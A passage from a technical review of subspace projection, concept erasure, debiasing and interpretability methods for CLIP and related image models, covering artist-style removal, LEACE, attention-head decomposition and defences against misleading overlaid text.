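A company that runs an image generator could delete the adjective subspace from every prompt to stop users from imitating artists. In Oldfield and colleagues' examples, the deletion blocked the styles of several artists, even when an artist's name appeared in differently worded sentences. It also blocked "stormy" and "red", so users could no longer describe how a picture should look.

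The group therefore built a narrower subspace from artists' names. They asked ChatGPT for 250 of the most famous painters and visual artists, then asked twice for more, which gave 830 names. They used the full names and the surnames alone as the target class in their formula, and subtracted the variation of all four parts of speech. Deleting the resulting 512 dimensions blocked artists' styles, but adjectives still affected the images. It also blocked the style of Qi Baishi, a painter not on the list, which suggests that the subspace captures something about artists in general.

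A result for one unlisted painter is weak evidence, especially when the deletion removes half of the embedding's dimensions. A stronger test would leave a hundred artists off the list and count how many of their styles the projection blocks. It would also need to check that the names of scientists and politicians still produce recognisable people.

For gore, ChatGPT supplied 371 words and phrases, and the group deleted 128 dimensions. Unless the group also subtracted other words, the projection removed cranberry juice from the generator's output too, presumably because it looks like blood.

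Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that removing a concept may change the rest of the picture. Even a minor change to a prompt or its embedding often produces a very different picture, and their projection doesn't guarantee that it will preserve the original layout. For example, removing the storm from a picture of a harbour may also change the harbour. The experiments that replaced one object in an embedding avoided this problem because they compared embeddings with real scenes instead of generating pictures.

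### Keeping content out of a borrowed style

Style transfer puts a new subject in the style of a reference picture. It often fails because objects from the reference appear in the result. Several methods try to prevent this by deleting a content subspace from the style embedding. Le and colleagues could delete only part of their content subspace because it also contained some of the style.

*CSD-VAR* (Nguyen, Luu and colleagues, 2025) learns two artificial words from a single picture, one for its content and one for its style. If the picture shows a dog, a language model lists 200 variations, such as "Golden Retriever" and "Bulldog". The method embeds these phrases with CLIP and, without first subtracting their mean, finds the ten strongest directions in the embeddings. During training, it deletes these directions from the embedding of the style word. Keeping the mean makes sense here because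 the mean contains what all the dogs have in common, although it also contains the shared text direction.

Without the deletion, the style similarity score fell from 0.564 to 0.503, and the score for how well the pictures matched their prompts fell from 0.330 to 0.289. Deleting three directions raised the style score to 0.561, almost the full benefit, but left the prompt score at 0.289, the same as deleting none. Neither score measures leakage directly, but if the prompt score reflects unwanted objects, pictures can score well on style despite a lot of leakage.

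Zhou and Chen (2026), in *CLeaR*, measure leakage more directly. They have an AI model describe what the reference picture shows and generate a second picture from that description. If f is the embedding of the reference and c is the embedding of the second picture, they subtract c from f and then project the result onto the orthogonal complement of c. The subtraction has no effect, because the projection P sends c to zero:

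P(f − c) = Pf − Pc = Pf

The method deletes a single direction, which differs from picture to picture. Zhou and Chen do this in five image encoders, including CLIP. They then adjust the pixels of a new picture until its five embeddings match the five edited ones, and give this picture to the generator as its style reference.

Leakage is measured as the similarity between DINO embeddings of the generated pictures and those of pictures showing the unwanted content. The method scored 0.066, compared with 0.168 for the best of eight other methods. But DINO is one of the five encoders that the method optimises against. With two encoders that it doesn't use, the method did about as well as the best rival (0.527 against 0.521 with SigLIP, and 0.748 against 0.751 with Nomic). Two AI models with no role in the method still gave it the best ratings for avoiding leaked content, 4.28 against 4.03 and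 3.92 against 3.58 on a scale from 1 to 5. The method therefore seems to reduce leakage, but by much less than the DINO scores suggest.

Papers also define leakage differently. Nguyen and colleagues compare pictures with the original reference and count a high DINO similarity as a good match in style, whereas Zhou and Chen count a high DINO similarity to the unwanted content as a failure.

Some styles are much harder than others to separate from their subjects. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the least leakage, Zhou and Chen's method scored 0.921 for Impressionism and 0.018 for Classicism. They explain that religious, mythological and historical scenes contain figures and symbols that are hard to list in a description. With line drawings, stick figures and icons, the new style picture was sometimes nearly empty and sometimes a copy of the reference. The generator also sometimes turned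 noise in the style picture into lines and blobs. These appear in neither the prompt nor the reference, but a viewer could easily mistake them for leaked content.

In one example, the description gave fairly precise control. When Zhou and Chen left either "tree" or "church steeple" out of it, that object returned to the style picture and the other didn't.

### Removing gender and race from CLIP

Projection can also reduce a model's reliance on gender or race. In *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) embed prompts that name the unwanted attribute, such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female". They use an orthogonal projection, P₀, to remove the span of these embeddings from the class-name embeddings, and leave the image embeddings unchanged. As in the searches with projected queries, projecting one side is enough to keep the removed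 directions from contributing to the score. The image embeddings still contain the information, so anyone who has them can train a gender classifier on them as easily as before.

A few prompts may not cover everything that CLIP associates with gender. Chuang and colleagues therefore add pairs such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", whose embeddings should coincide once gender is gone. For a set S of such pairs, with embeddings zᵢ and zⱼ, they choose the matrix P that minimises

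‖P − P₀‖² + (λ/|S|) Σ ‖Pzᵢ − Pzⱼ‖²

The solution applies a correction before the projection. Along each of its main directions, the correction divides the embedding's component by 1 + λs, where s is the mean squared difference between the pairs in that direction. With λ = 1,000, which the group uses for classification, a component shrinks to one eleventh of its size if s = 0.01 and by only about 1% if s = 0.00001.

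| | CLIP | Projection | Projection with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds: worst group | 45.3 | 61.4 | 68.8 |
| Birds: average | 84.4 | 86.4 | 84.5 |
| Hair colour: worst group | 72.8 | 71.1 | 76.1 |
| Hair colour: average | 87.6 | 87.0 | 86.2 |

*Accuracy in per cent with ViT-L/14, from Chuang and colleagues. The groups combine bird type with background and hair colour with gender.*

The pairs improved accuracy for the worst group on both image sets but slightly lowered average accuracy on hair colour. The plain projection's figures for birds are less certain, because the paper prints the same numbers for another model on hair colour, and one set may be a copying error. Researchers also disagree about whether the portraits reveal a bias. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) left them out of its tests because it found no significant gender bias in zero-shot CLIP.

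Chuang and colleagues searched for images with prompts such as "a photo of a smart person" and checked who appeared in the top 1,000 results. With ViT-B/32, their score for gender imbalance fell from 0.206 to 0.102, which means the larger group's share fell from about 61% to 55%. With ViT-L/14, the gender score hardly changed (0.206 to 0.200), but the score for racial imbalance fell from 0.768 to 0.461.

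*Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) retested the method on gender with ViT-B/32. Four of six measures of bias improved and two got worse. All five measures of CLIP's general performance fell, one from 63.39% to 60.37%.

The generator Stable Diffusion also works from CLIP's text embeddings. Chuang and colleagues fitted a correction to 80 job titles and tested it on 20 others. They used only the pairs and skipped the projection, because they wanted to balance men and women in the pictures, not remove gender. Annotators labelled 500 pictures from each version of the model. With the original model, on average 83% of the people shown in a profession were of the same gender. The correction lowered this to 76%.

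The embeddings changed much more than the pictures. For the test professions, the correction reduced the distance between prompts naming a man and prompts naming a woman from 0.54 to 0.16. Much of the remaining imbalance may come from the generator's defaults or from gender associations in other parts of the embedding. Even if the embedding of "doctor" contained no information about gender, the generator would still have to show a man, a woman or someone whose gender is unclear.

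Complete removal isn't always desirable either, since a caption for a photograph that clearly shows a woman may need to mention her gender. *BioPro* (2025) finds gender directions from images that differ only in gender, but removes an embedding's component along them only if that component is small. It aims to keep gender where it is explicit and remove it where a model would be guessing.

Later methods delete larger subspaces. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) trains a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute, deletes the direction it uses, and repeats this on what is left. It then replaces the deleted component with a neutral average, taken from examples whose attribute a classifier is least sure of. According to the paper, stopping early can leave some of the attribute readable, while deleting more can damage other meanings. *IsoAct* (2026) used linear probes to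 test whether several methods had removed age, gender and race from CLIP's embeddings of faces. The best method depended on the attribute, and one that preserved more of CLIP's retrieval performance removed little of the protected information.

### What linear erasure guarantees

An attribute can be exactly erased from embeddings, so that no linear classifier can predict it better than a constant guess. Belrose and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that this happens if and only if every group has the same average embedding. "Better" means a lower loss, and the result holds for any convex loss function, including cross-entropy, which most classifiers use.

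Half of the proof shows that if women and men have the same average embedding, a linear classifier with a convex loss can't do better than a constant guess. The classifier's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average embedding, so its average output is the same for women and men. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over each group is at least as large as the loss at that average output. Giving everyone that output would therefore do at least as well as the classifier.

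LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the embeddings. Suppose an embedding is (g + b, b), where g is +1 for women and −1 for men, and b is the brightness of the photograph, which is independent of gender and has mean 0 and variance 1. Only the first coordinate differs between women and men on average, so an orthogonal projection deletes it and leaves (0, b). LEACE replaces the first coordinate with its best linear estimate from the second, which gives (b, b). Both methods remove gender, but the mean squared change is 2 for the orthogonal projection and 1 for LEACE.

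The guarantee applies only to linear classifiers on the data used to fit the method. If women's embeddings were at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and men's at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both groups would average (0, 0), and LEACE would change nothing. A nonlinear classifier could still identify gender every time by multiplying the two coordinates. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can hide an attribute from all nonlinear classifiers without damaging the embeddings, unless someone knows in detail how the data arose.

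*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information about an attribute remains in encoded photographs of celebrities after LEACE. The researchers erased one attribute at a time from the vectors of four encoders, including CLIP, whose vectors they took just before projection into the space shared with text. They scored each classifier by how often it ranked a random face with the attribute above one without it, so guessing scores 50%. On the faces used for fitting, a linear classifier scored exactly 50%, as the theorem requires. On new faces, linear classifiers scored 54% to 55%, but small neural networks scored 86% to 90%. LEACE therefore largely hid the attributes from linear classifiers but left most of the information in place.

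Low linear scores are therefore weak evidence of removal here, just as they were for colours in the two-object scenes, and the *IsoAct* results have the same limitation.

He and colleagues also prove that erasing an attribute can conflict with keeping useful information. Suppose 80% of the women and 40% of the men in a collection are smiling. A score of 1 for a smile and 0 for no smile averages 0.8 for women and 0.4 for men, but linear erasure requires these averages to be equal. If a smile still adds 1 to the score, women must score 0.4 lower than men with the same expression, so the score helps predict gender when the expression is known. If a smile instead adds a different amount for women than for men, that difference also reveals gender.

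This may explain a result that Belrose and colleagues got with short biographies. They erased gender from the language model BERT's embeddings of the biographies, then used the embeddings to predict professions. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and a measure of the difference in accuracy between women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the profession classifier on the erased embeddings, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but this measure rose to 0.158. Professions are associated with gender, so gender could still be partly readable within each profession.

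He and colleagues propose erasing an attribute separately within each category of the useful label. They tested this on chest X-rays, using an encoder trained on such images. The useful label was a collapsed lung, and the private attribute was a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Ordinary LEACE reduced a linear classifier's score for detecting a collapsed lung from 90.7% to 73.1%, while their version reduced it only to 86.5%. Neither method hid the chest tubes, which were about equally detectable among patients with the same diagnosis (77.1% after ordinary LEACE and 76.7% after their version).

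### Changing behaviour through an unused direction

An edit can change a model's output in the expected way even if the model doesn't normally use the edited subspace. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this in language models. They studied patching, in which a researcher replaces part of the model's internal state for one input with the same part from another input. For a single direction v of length 1, patching from input A into input B gives

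b + (v·a − v·b)v

where a and b are the internal states for A and B.

Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first is +1 for red pictures and −1 for blue ones, but the rest of the model ignores it. The second is 0 for every normal picture, though the model would answer "red" if it were positive. A red picture has the state (1, 0), and a blue one has (−1, 0). Let v be the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. Patching from the red picture into the blue one gives

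(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The model now answers "red" because the patch combined a coordinate that the model doesn't use with one that normally never changes. The new answer is therefore misleading evidence that the model stores colour in v. Patching the first coordinate alone, or both coordinates together, gives (1, 0), which has no effect on the answer.

Deleting v causes the same problem. The red picture's state becomes (0.5, −0.5), and the blue one's becomes (−0.5, 0.5). The second coordinate moves away from 0 in both cases, so a deletion can also change the output through a route the model never uses on normal inputs.

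Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a real language model, using a method that searches for effective patches. Patching it changed which name the model chose to complete a sentence, although earlier research had found that the part of the model containing it contributed almost nothing to this task. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that passed additional checks, so they don't reject subspace patching in general. They argue that a change in the output is not enough evidence by itself.

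Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. The objection is reasonable if one applies the definition mechanically. A model can use a direction that includes a part it ignores, as long as the other part also varies on normal inputs. In the example with red and blue pictures, the second coordinate never varies, so the problem remains whether or not one calls it an illusion.

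Neither paper tested CLIP, but the warning applies to generators that receive projected embeddings. Deleting 768 dimensions may move an embedding to a region that no ordinary prompt reaches. The picture then shows how the generator responds to an unusual input, which may differ from how it normally uses those dimensions.

### Tests of selective change

A convincing test would start with prompts that combine every object with every appearance, so that snow doesn't always come with penguins. After editing one part of each embedding, researchers would measure all the listed properties of the generated pictures, not just the intended one. They would then compare these pictures with ones generated from the same noise after random edits that move the embeddings just as far. A selective deletion of "snowy" should remove snow much more often than a random edit does, but change the animal, its pose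 and the layout no more often.

Comparing with random deletions can greatly change how a result looks. When Belrose and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information from every layer of a seven-billion-parameter language model, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Deleting random subspaces of the same size left the error at 0.69. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24, so a researcher using only that method would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

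The *CLeaR* results show that the people or models judging the pictures should have no role in making the edit. Repeating the test with a second, separately trained generator would help identify changes that come from one generator's defaults. Researchers would also check that ordinary prompts already differ along the edited directions and that these natural differences affect the picture, to rule out the possibility that the edit works through a route the model doesn't normally use.

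Replacement is a harder test than deletion. A deletion may appear to work because it makes the whole picture plainer. If researchers take the appearance part from "a snowy mountain" and put it into the embedding of "a sunny harbour", the generated image should show a snowy harbour with the same boats as before and no mountain.

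## Evidence from inside the image encoder

Most of the splits described so far divide the final embedding. A split between colour and shape might reflect different layers of the encoder computing each one, or it might only be a convenient way to sort the layers' output.

### The embedding as a sum

CLIP's image encoder is often a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into square patches and represents each patch with a vector called a token. One extra token, the class token, belongs to no patch and eventually becomes the embedding. The tokens pass through a stack of layers (24 in ViT-L/14). Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a token instead of replacing it, and researchers call the running total the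 residual stream.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used these additions to take the embedding apart. If x₀ is the contribution of the class token's starting value, then

x = x₀ + Σ c_head + Σ c_MLP

where each c is the direct contribution of one head or one MLP. Every contribution lies in the space that CLIP's images and texts share. The dot product of an image with a text is therefore also a sum, with one term per component. A head's contribution splits further into one part per patch, which shows where in the picture the evidence for a text came from. Heat maps made this way classified 75.2% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 70.3% for the best of six other methods.

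To find out which components matter, the group replaced the components' contributions with averages over many images, which removes information about the particular picture. Doing this to all the MLPs lowered ViT-L/14's ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Averaging all the attention layers except the last four also made little difference, but averaging those four as well lowered accuracy drastically. These tests measure only direct effects, so an early layer may still be essential because later heads depend on its output.

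### Descriptions for individual heads

Gandelsman and colleagues used an algorithm called TextSpan to describe each of the 64 attention heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14. TextSpan starts with a pool of 3,498 image descriptions written by ChatGPT and picks the one whose direction accounts for the most variation in the head's output across images. It then removes that direction from the head's outputs and from the remaining descriptions, and repeats the search.

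Some heads had lists with an obvious theme. One list included "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval". Others mainly described colours, textures, numbers, letters or places. Many heads had no clear theme. The group thinks the pool may have lacked the right descriptions, or some heads may have a clear role only in combination with others.

Accuracy was still 72.77% with 60 descriptions per head and averages in place of everything else. The large number of descriptions helps explain this. Each of these heads works internally with 64 numbers, so its contributions span at most 64 dimensions, and almost any 60 different directions within that space would preserve most of them. The comparison with other pools is more informative. At every size from 10 to 60 descriptions per head, ChatGPT's descriptions preserved more accuracy than common English words or random directions.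 However, the researchers had added more examples of the patterns they found to the pool, such as extra colours, which makes a list with a single theme more likely.

Removing heads is a better test of the labels. In the Waterbirds pictures, CLIP tends to mistake a water bird on land for a land bird. Gandelsman and colleagues used the descriptions to mark the heads that seemed to represent locations, then replaced those heads' contributions with averages. The table shows the accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background.

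| Heads removed | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Random heads | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
| Location heads | 57.5 | 72.9 | 43.3 |

*Worst-group accuracy in per cent, from Gandelsman and colleagues. The row for random heads gives the best of five attempts, each with ten heads.*

The labels helped in all three models, and comparing them with the best random attempt is a strict test. But removing random heads produced ten of the 25 points gained with ViT-L/14, and the gain with the largest model was small.

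Removing a head is different from removing a subspace. Suppose the first axis of the embedding carries colour and the second carries shape. If a "colour" head contributes (3, 1) and the other components contribute a total of (1, 4), the embedding is (4, 5). Projecting out the colour axis leaves (0, 5), whereas removing the colour head leaves (1, 4), which still contains some colour and has lost some shape. This overlap is hard to avoid in CLIP. If each of the 64 late heads used its full 64 dimensions, keeping them separate would require 4,096 dimensions, but the embedding has only 768.

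Other work extends the method to more components and models. MLP neurons have little direct effect, so Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, traced their influence through later attention heads. They described each neuron with a few words and used the descriptions to generate images that mislead the model. This is a harder test of a label than finding images that fit it. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* maps the components of other vision transformers into CLIP's space, so that text can describe them too.

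### Heads that read text

Written words provide the clearest example of different parts of the encoder doing different work. In *Dyslexify*, linear probes on the class token could barely identify a word overlaid on an image in the early layers, but their accuracy rose sharply in the second half of the network. Accuracy for the pictured object rose gradually throughout. Attention layers usually raised the accuracy of both probes and MLP layers usually lowered it, so *Dyslexify* focused its search on attention heads.

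The researchers added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention to the picture fell on the text. They then switched heads off in order of this score, keeping a head off only if that improved accuracy on photographs with misleading words. A switched-off head adds nothing to the class token, but the patch tokens still receive its output. The researchers stopped when switching off another head would have lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by a full percentage point, or when ten heads in a row had failed to help. This procedure selected 8 heads in the smallest of five models and 24 to 29 in the others, at most about a tenth of each model's heads.

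This search needs labelled images, but *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* finds the text-reading heads with two scores that require no class labels. It first trains a network related to a sparse autoencoder to express each head's output as a few active features. A feature's clarity score is the average similarity between the images that activate it most. A feature for ducks responds to images that look alike, while a feature for writing responds to book covers, shop signs and watermarks, which have little in common besides text. A head whose features have unusually low clarity is therefore a candidate for reading text. The text attribution score uses images with a strip of text along one side and measures how much the patches with text support a feature compared with the other patches.

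The intervention then moves the class token's attention away from the picture and back to itself in the chosen heads.

| Method | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 | Materzyńska photographs | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Learned prefix (Azuma and Matsui) | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| *Dyslexify* | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
| Low clarity | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
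| High text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 |

*Accuracy in per cent at naming the object, averaged over five CLIP models, from the label-free study. The last three columns are collections of images with misleading words.*

The advantage over *Dyslexify* may be smaller than it appears in the table. The table's figures come from a rerun. *Dyslexify*'s published results, obtained under a somewhat different protocol, average 68.5%, 70.7% and 72.2% on the same three collections. Suppressing a head only when its output is unusually strong reduced the loss on ordinary photographs to 0.2 or 0.3 points, but gave somewhat less protection.

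The label-free study also switched off random sets of late heads, 20 sets per model. On average, this changed accuracy on attacked images by −5.1 to +7.9 points, depending on the model, while switching off heads chosen by clarity added 12.8 to 23.3 points. The best random set for the largest model added 12.6 points, almost as much as the chosen heads, so a single random set would have been a poor control.

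Switching the heads off removes only part of the model's ability to read. When models chose from a short list of possible answers to identify words in photographs, *Dyslexify* lowered accuracy by 12 to 31 percentage points, but the largest model still identified 54.5% of the words.

### Source and direction

Neither study tests the spelling projection of Materzyńska and colleagues on the same models, so the comparison is rough. That projection raised accuracy by 27.8 points on their photographs of labelled objects and lowered it by 6.3 points on ImageNet. On the same photographs, *Dyslexify* raised accuracy by 31.1 points in its smallest model but only 10.0 in the next larger one. On a 100-class part of ImageNet, accuracy rose by 0.6 points in the smaller model and fell by 0.2 in the larger. Suppressing heads seems to do less harm to ImageNet accuracy, but it doesn't always bring a larger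 gain on the photographs.

The difference probably comes from how the two methods work. The word "pizza" can mislead CLIP only if it moves the image embedding towards the caption "pizza". A real pizza also moves the embedding towards that caption, but largely through other heads. A projection acts on this shared direction regardless of which heads contributed to it, so it can't fully block the word without also weakening the evidence for real pizzas. Suppressing the reading heads removes the word's contribution before it is combined with those of other heads. Some information may therefore be easier to separate by its source than by its direction in the final embedding.

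### How well the labels hold up

The ranking of text-reading heads by clarity was stable when the label-free study retrained its features for ViT-B/16 from different random starting points, with correlations of at least 0.989 between rankings. But "text-reading" may be the wrong name, because these heads seem to respond to the look of writing, whether or not it is legible. When scrambled letters replaced the real words, the text attribution score ranked the heads almost identically in ViT-B/16 (a correlation of 0.98) and similarly in ViT-H/14 (0.79).

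Some "text heads" may not be specific to writing. In ViT-B/16, a plain or empty border in place of the text predicted the effects of suppressing individual heads about as well as real words did (correlations of about 0.55 and 0.57). In ViT-H/14, borders and patterns without text predicted these effects much less well than words did (at most 0.18, against 0.35). The name "text head" is therefore better justified in the larger model.

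A head's behaviour can also vary between pictures. In one example, a head's features responded to a neon sign reading "cauliflower" but not to a sticker reading "pot", while another head's features covered "pot" fully and "cauliflower" only in part. Text recognition may be spread across several heads, so a label for one head describes only what it tends to respond to. These checks concern heads labelled for writing, and the studies described here did not test the labels for colour, shape and texture in a comparable way.

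### Neurons, rotations and general linear maps

A network can keep two properties apart even if no single neuron or head specialises in either. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested how much freedom it takes to find such a separation. They multiply the activity h of a late layer by a matrix Q and divide the result, z = Qh, into a content block, a style block and a remainder. They compare three kinds of matrix:

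- A reordering only shuffles the neurons, so each neuron belongs to one block.
- A rotation mixes neurons but preserves all lengths and angles, so the blocks correspond to perpendicular subspaces.
- A general invertible map can also stretch directions and use subspaces that aren't perpendicular.

The training images combine 800 photographs with the styles of 800 paintings, giving 640,000 pictures. The loss pulls pictures of the same scene together in the content block and pictures with the same style together in the style block. The test set combines 100 new scenes with 100 new styles, so every picture has 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style.

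For each picture, Saha and colleagues retrieve the 99 nearest neighbours in the content block and the 99 nearest in the style block. The content score is the share of content-block neighbours that show the same scene as the picture, divided by the same share for style-block neighbours. The style score is the share of style-block neighbours that have the same style as the picture, divided by the same share for content-block neighbours. A score of 1 means the two blocks do equally well and nothing has been separated.

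| Model | Reordering | Rotation | General map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base | 1.0 / 1.1 | 2.6 / 7.2 | 5.3 / 16.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 1.7 / 0.9 | 3.4 / 7.4 | 10.1 / 15.3 |
| ViT-Base | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.6 / 6.4 | 2.8 / 11.8 |
| DINO ViT-Base | 1.4 / 1.7 | 2.3 / 5.1 | 7.7 / 14.0 |
| VGG-19 | 1.1 / 1.4 | 1.6 / 3.5 | 3.7 / 9.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.0 / 1.3 | 1.1 / 1.2 | 1.2 / 1.2 |

*Content score / style score, from Saha and colleagues.*

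In most models, single neurons hardly separate content from style, rotations do better, and general maps do best. No map worked well for the ResNet family. The paper reports scores for 22 vision models from the six families in the table, but none for CLIP. The pattern may well hold for CLIP's vision transformers, but these results don't show that it does.

There was also a good deal of leakage between the blocks, despite the high scores. With the general map on Swin-Base, an image's nearest neighbour in the style block showed the same scene 69% as often as its nearest neighbour in the content block did. Style leaked much less into the content block, where the nearest neighbour shared the image's style 14% as often as in the style block.

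Several controls suggest that the map, though flexible, can't separate just anything. With shuffled content and style labels, the scores stayed close to 1. The map also failed to separate the content of handwritten digits from the digits' identity, which the content already determines, and isolated neither.

Stretching is a more serious problem for the interpretation. A map can improve retrieval by enlarging one property without removing the other, as the colour map of Fioresi and colleagues did. Some maps in Saha and colleagues' tests stretched certain directions about 10,000 times more than others. The advantage over rotations could come from this stretching, from the freedom to use directions that aren't perpendicular, or from both. A probe for content in the style block would help settle this.

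### Deletion in recurrent networks

Saha and colleagues have stronger evidence from recurrent networks, which process their input step by step. In one task, a network receives noisy motion and colour signals, and a cue determines which it should report. The researchers deleted one block at every step and let the network continue.

| Deleted | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2 | 87.2 |
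| Motion block | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| Colour block | 84.6 | 55.8 |
| Remainder | 72.4 | 72.0 |

*Accuracy in per cent with a general linear map, averaged over ten networks. Guessing gives 50%.*

Each deletion mainly damaged the intended ability. No reordering or rotation produced such selective damage. Stretching within a block can't explain the result, because deleting a block and mapping back to the original neurons removes the same thing however large the block's values were. The freedom to use non-perpendicular directions must therefore have mattered. The part outside the two named blocks also contributed to both abilities, so those blocks don't account for the whole computation.

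The same networks show why reading information from a direction is weak evidence that a network uses that direction. A single direction predicted the strength of the motion signal with an R² of 0.77, but deleting it changed accuracy by less than half a point.

In a second experiment, one network learned 11 tasks. Deletion separated two tasks with nothing in common, but it hardly separated tasks that shared part of their computation, even with the most favourable settings. If recognising an object and recognising an action share steps in the same way, there may be no clean split between them.

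This kind of deletion test was not run on the vision models. Saha and colleagues suggest removing the content subspace next, to check whether object recognition fails while texture judgements remain intact.

### Local neighbourhoods

Saha and colleagues look for one set of directions that works for every picture. In *Through the LENS*, Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026) argue that this approach can miss structure that is simple only locally. For example, describing all the points on a circle takes two dimensions, but close to any one point a single direction is nearly enough. That direction is horizontal at the top of the circle and vertical at the side, so no single direction works everywhere.

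The group studied LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, which generate text about pictures by passing image patches to a language model. It analysed the language model's residual stream, where patches and words come together, rather than CLIP's image encoder. Its method describes each token's vector as

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

where μₖ is the centre of neighbourhood k, the ten columns of Wₖ are that neighbourhood's own directions, and z gives the position along them. Each layer has 8,192 neighbourhoods.

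Some neighbourhoods contain both image patches and words, such as one for polar bears in Qwen3-VL. In LLaVA, layer 8 had no neighbourhoods with a substantial share of both, layer 16 had 55 and layer 29 had 472. In Qwen3-VL, the number fell from 464 at layer 9 to 61 at layer 18, then rose to 128 at layer 27. The overlap between images and text therefore depends on the model and the layer, which is another reason to be careful about transferring subspaces from words to images.

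To test whether the neighbourhoods affect the output, Kachko and colleagues moved vectors part of the way towards a chosen centre and scored the generated text from 0 to 2 for relevance and fluency. Moving LLaVA's image tokens towards centres made up mainly of image patches at layer 8 gave a median score of 1.31. Two methods that add a fixed direction scored 0.23 and 0.09. In a human evaluation of 80 outputs, the neighbourhood method had a median of 1.64, compared with about 0.3 for the fixed directions and 1.43 for naming the concept in the prompt.

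This is good evidence that the centres influence the models' output, but it doesn't test the local directions, because the edit uses only μₖ. It also doesn't test whether an edit can change one property without changing others, since moving a vector towards a typical example can alter many properties at once.

A retrieval test that used the local directions matched photographs of 1,000 kinds of object with pictures of the objects' written names. In layer 27 of Qwen3-VL, the right match came first in 14.9% of cases with the original vectors and in 48.6% with neighbourhoods and local positions. In LLaVA, the rate stayed below 5%.

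In the *StyleComposer* experiments, the same colour or texture edit moved the CLIP embeddings of different scenes in quite different directions. This suggests that one factor, such as colour, may need different directions in different neighbourhoods of CLIP's embedding space, a possibility Kachko and colleagues did not test. A single style subspace could still contain all those directions, but it would need more dimensions, and one fixed edit within it would not suit every picture.

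### Whether CLIP uses the separated parts

Suppressing a component can change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use, so evidence from unaltered inputs is important too. *Dyslexify* provides some for written words by examining a head in the smallest model that attends more to the picture when text is present. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, the strength of this attention fell into two clusters, and the photographs in the higher cluster contained writing such as watermarks and copyright tags. Together with the effects of suppression, this makes it likely that CLIP normally relies on a limited set of heads to turn writing into evidence about an image.

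The evidence for location heads is weaker because it comes mainly from one image set and varies with model size. For colour, shape and texture, Gandelsman and colleagues show examples of a head's output being used to retrieve similar images, but they don't measure how removing the head affects CLIP.

None of these experiments tests whether the noun, adjective or style subspaces correspond to parts of CLIP's computation. The sum over components offers a way to check. If P projects onto the adjective subspace, then

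Px = Px₀ + Σ Pc_head + Σ Pc_MLP

and each term shows how much one component puts into that subspace. If most of the variation came from heads for colour and texture, and suppressing them impaired judgements of appearance but not of objects, the subspace would match a real division of labour in the encoder. If nearly every head contributed, the subspace could still be useful for sorting the output, but its name would not describe a separate part of the computation.

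## Sparse features and the judgement of human readers

A subspace that matched a real functional division inside CLIP would still be hard to interpret, because it might have hundreds of dimensions and its projection doesn't show which directions within it are worth naming. Several groups therefore look for smaller units that people can interpret one at a time. They assume that any one picture involves only a few of the many things a model can represent, so they choose units that can describe each embedding a few at a time.

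### A short list of dictionary words

SpLiCE, the method of *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, takes its units from language. Its vocabulary consists of the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large set of web captions, without near-duplicates. Bhalla and colleagues subtract the mean image embedding from each image and the mean word embedding from each word, which removes the constant part of the modality gap, and rescale the results to length 1. If the columns of C are the word vectors and z is the image, the method finds the weights w ≥ 0 that minimise

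‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ Σᵢ wᵢ

The first term keeps the weighted sum of words close to the image. The second penalizes weight, which drives most weights to zero and typically leaves 5 to 20 words. The method allows no negative weights because "minus tiger" doesn't describe anything in particular.

The penalty on total weight also influences which words appear. Suppose "yellow" and "fruit" are perpendicular and "lemon" lies halfway between them. An image located exactly at "lemon" can be written as 1 × lemon, with a total weight of 1, or as 0.71 × yellow + 0.71 × fruit, with a total weight of about 1.41. SpLiCE selects "lemon" because its total is lower, and would do so even if CLIP stored colour and kind of object separately. The nouns that dominate SpLiCE's lists are therefore partly a product of the penalty, and are weaker evidence about CLIP than they seem.

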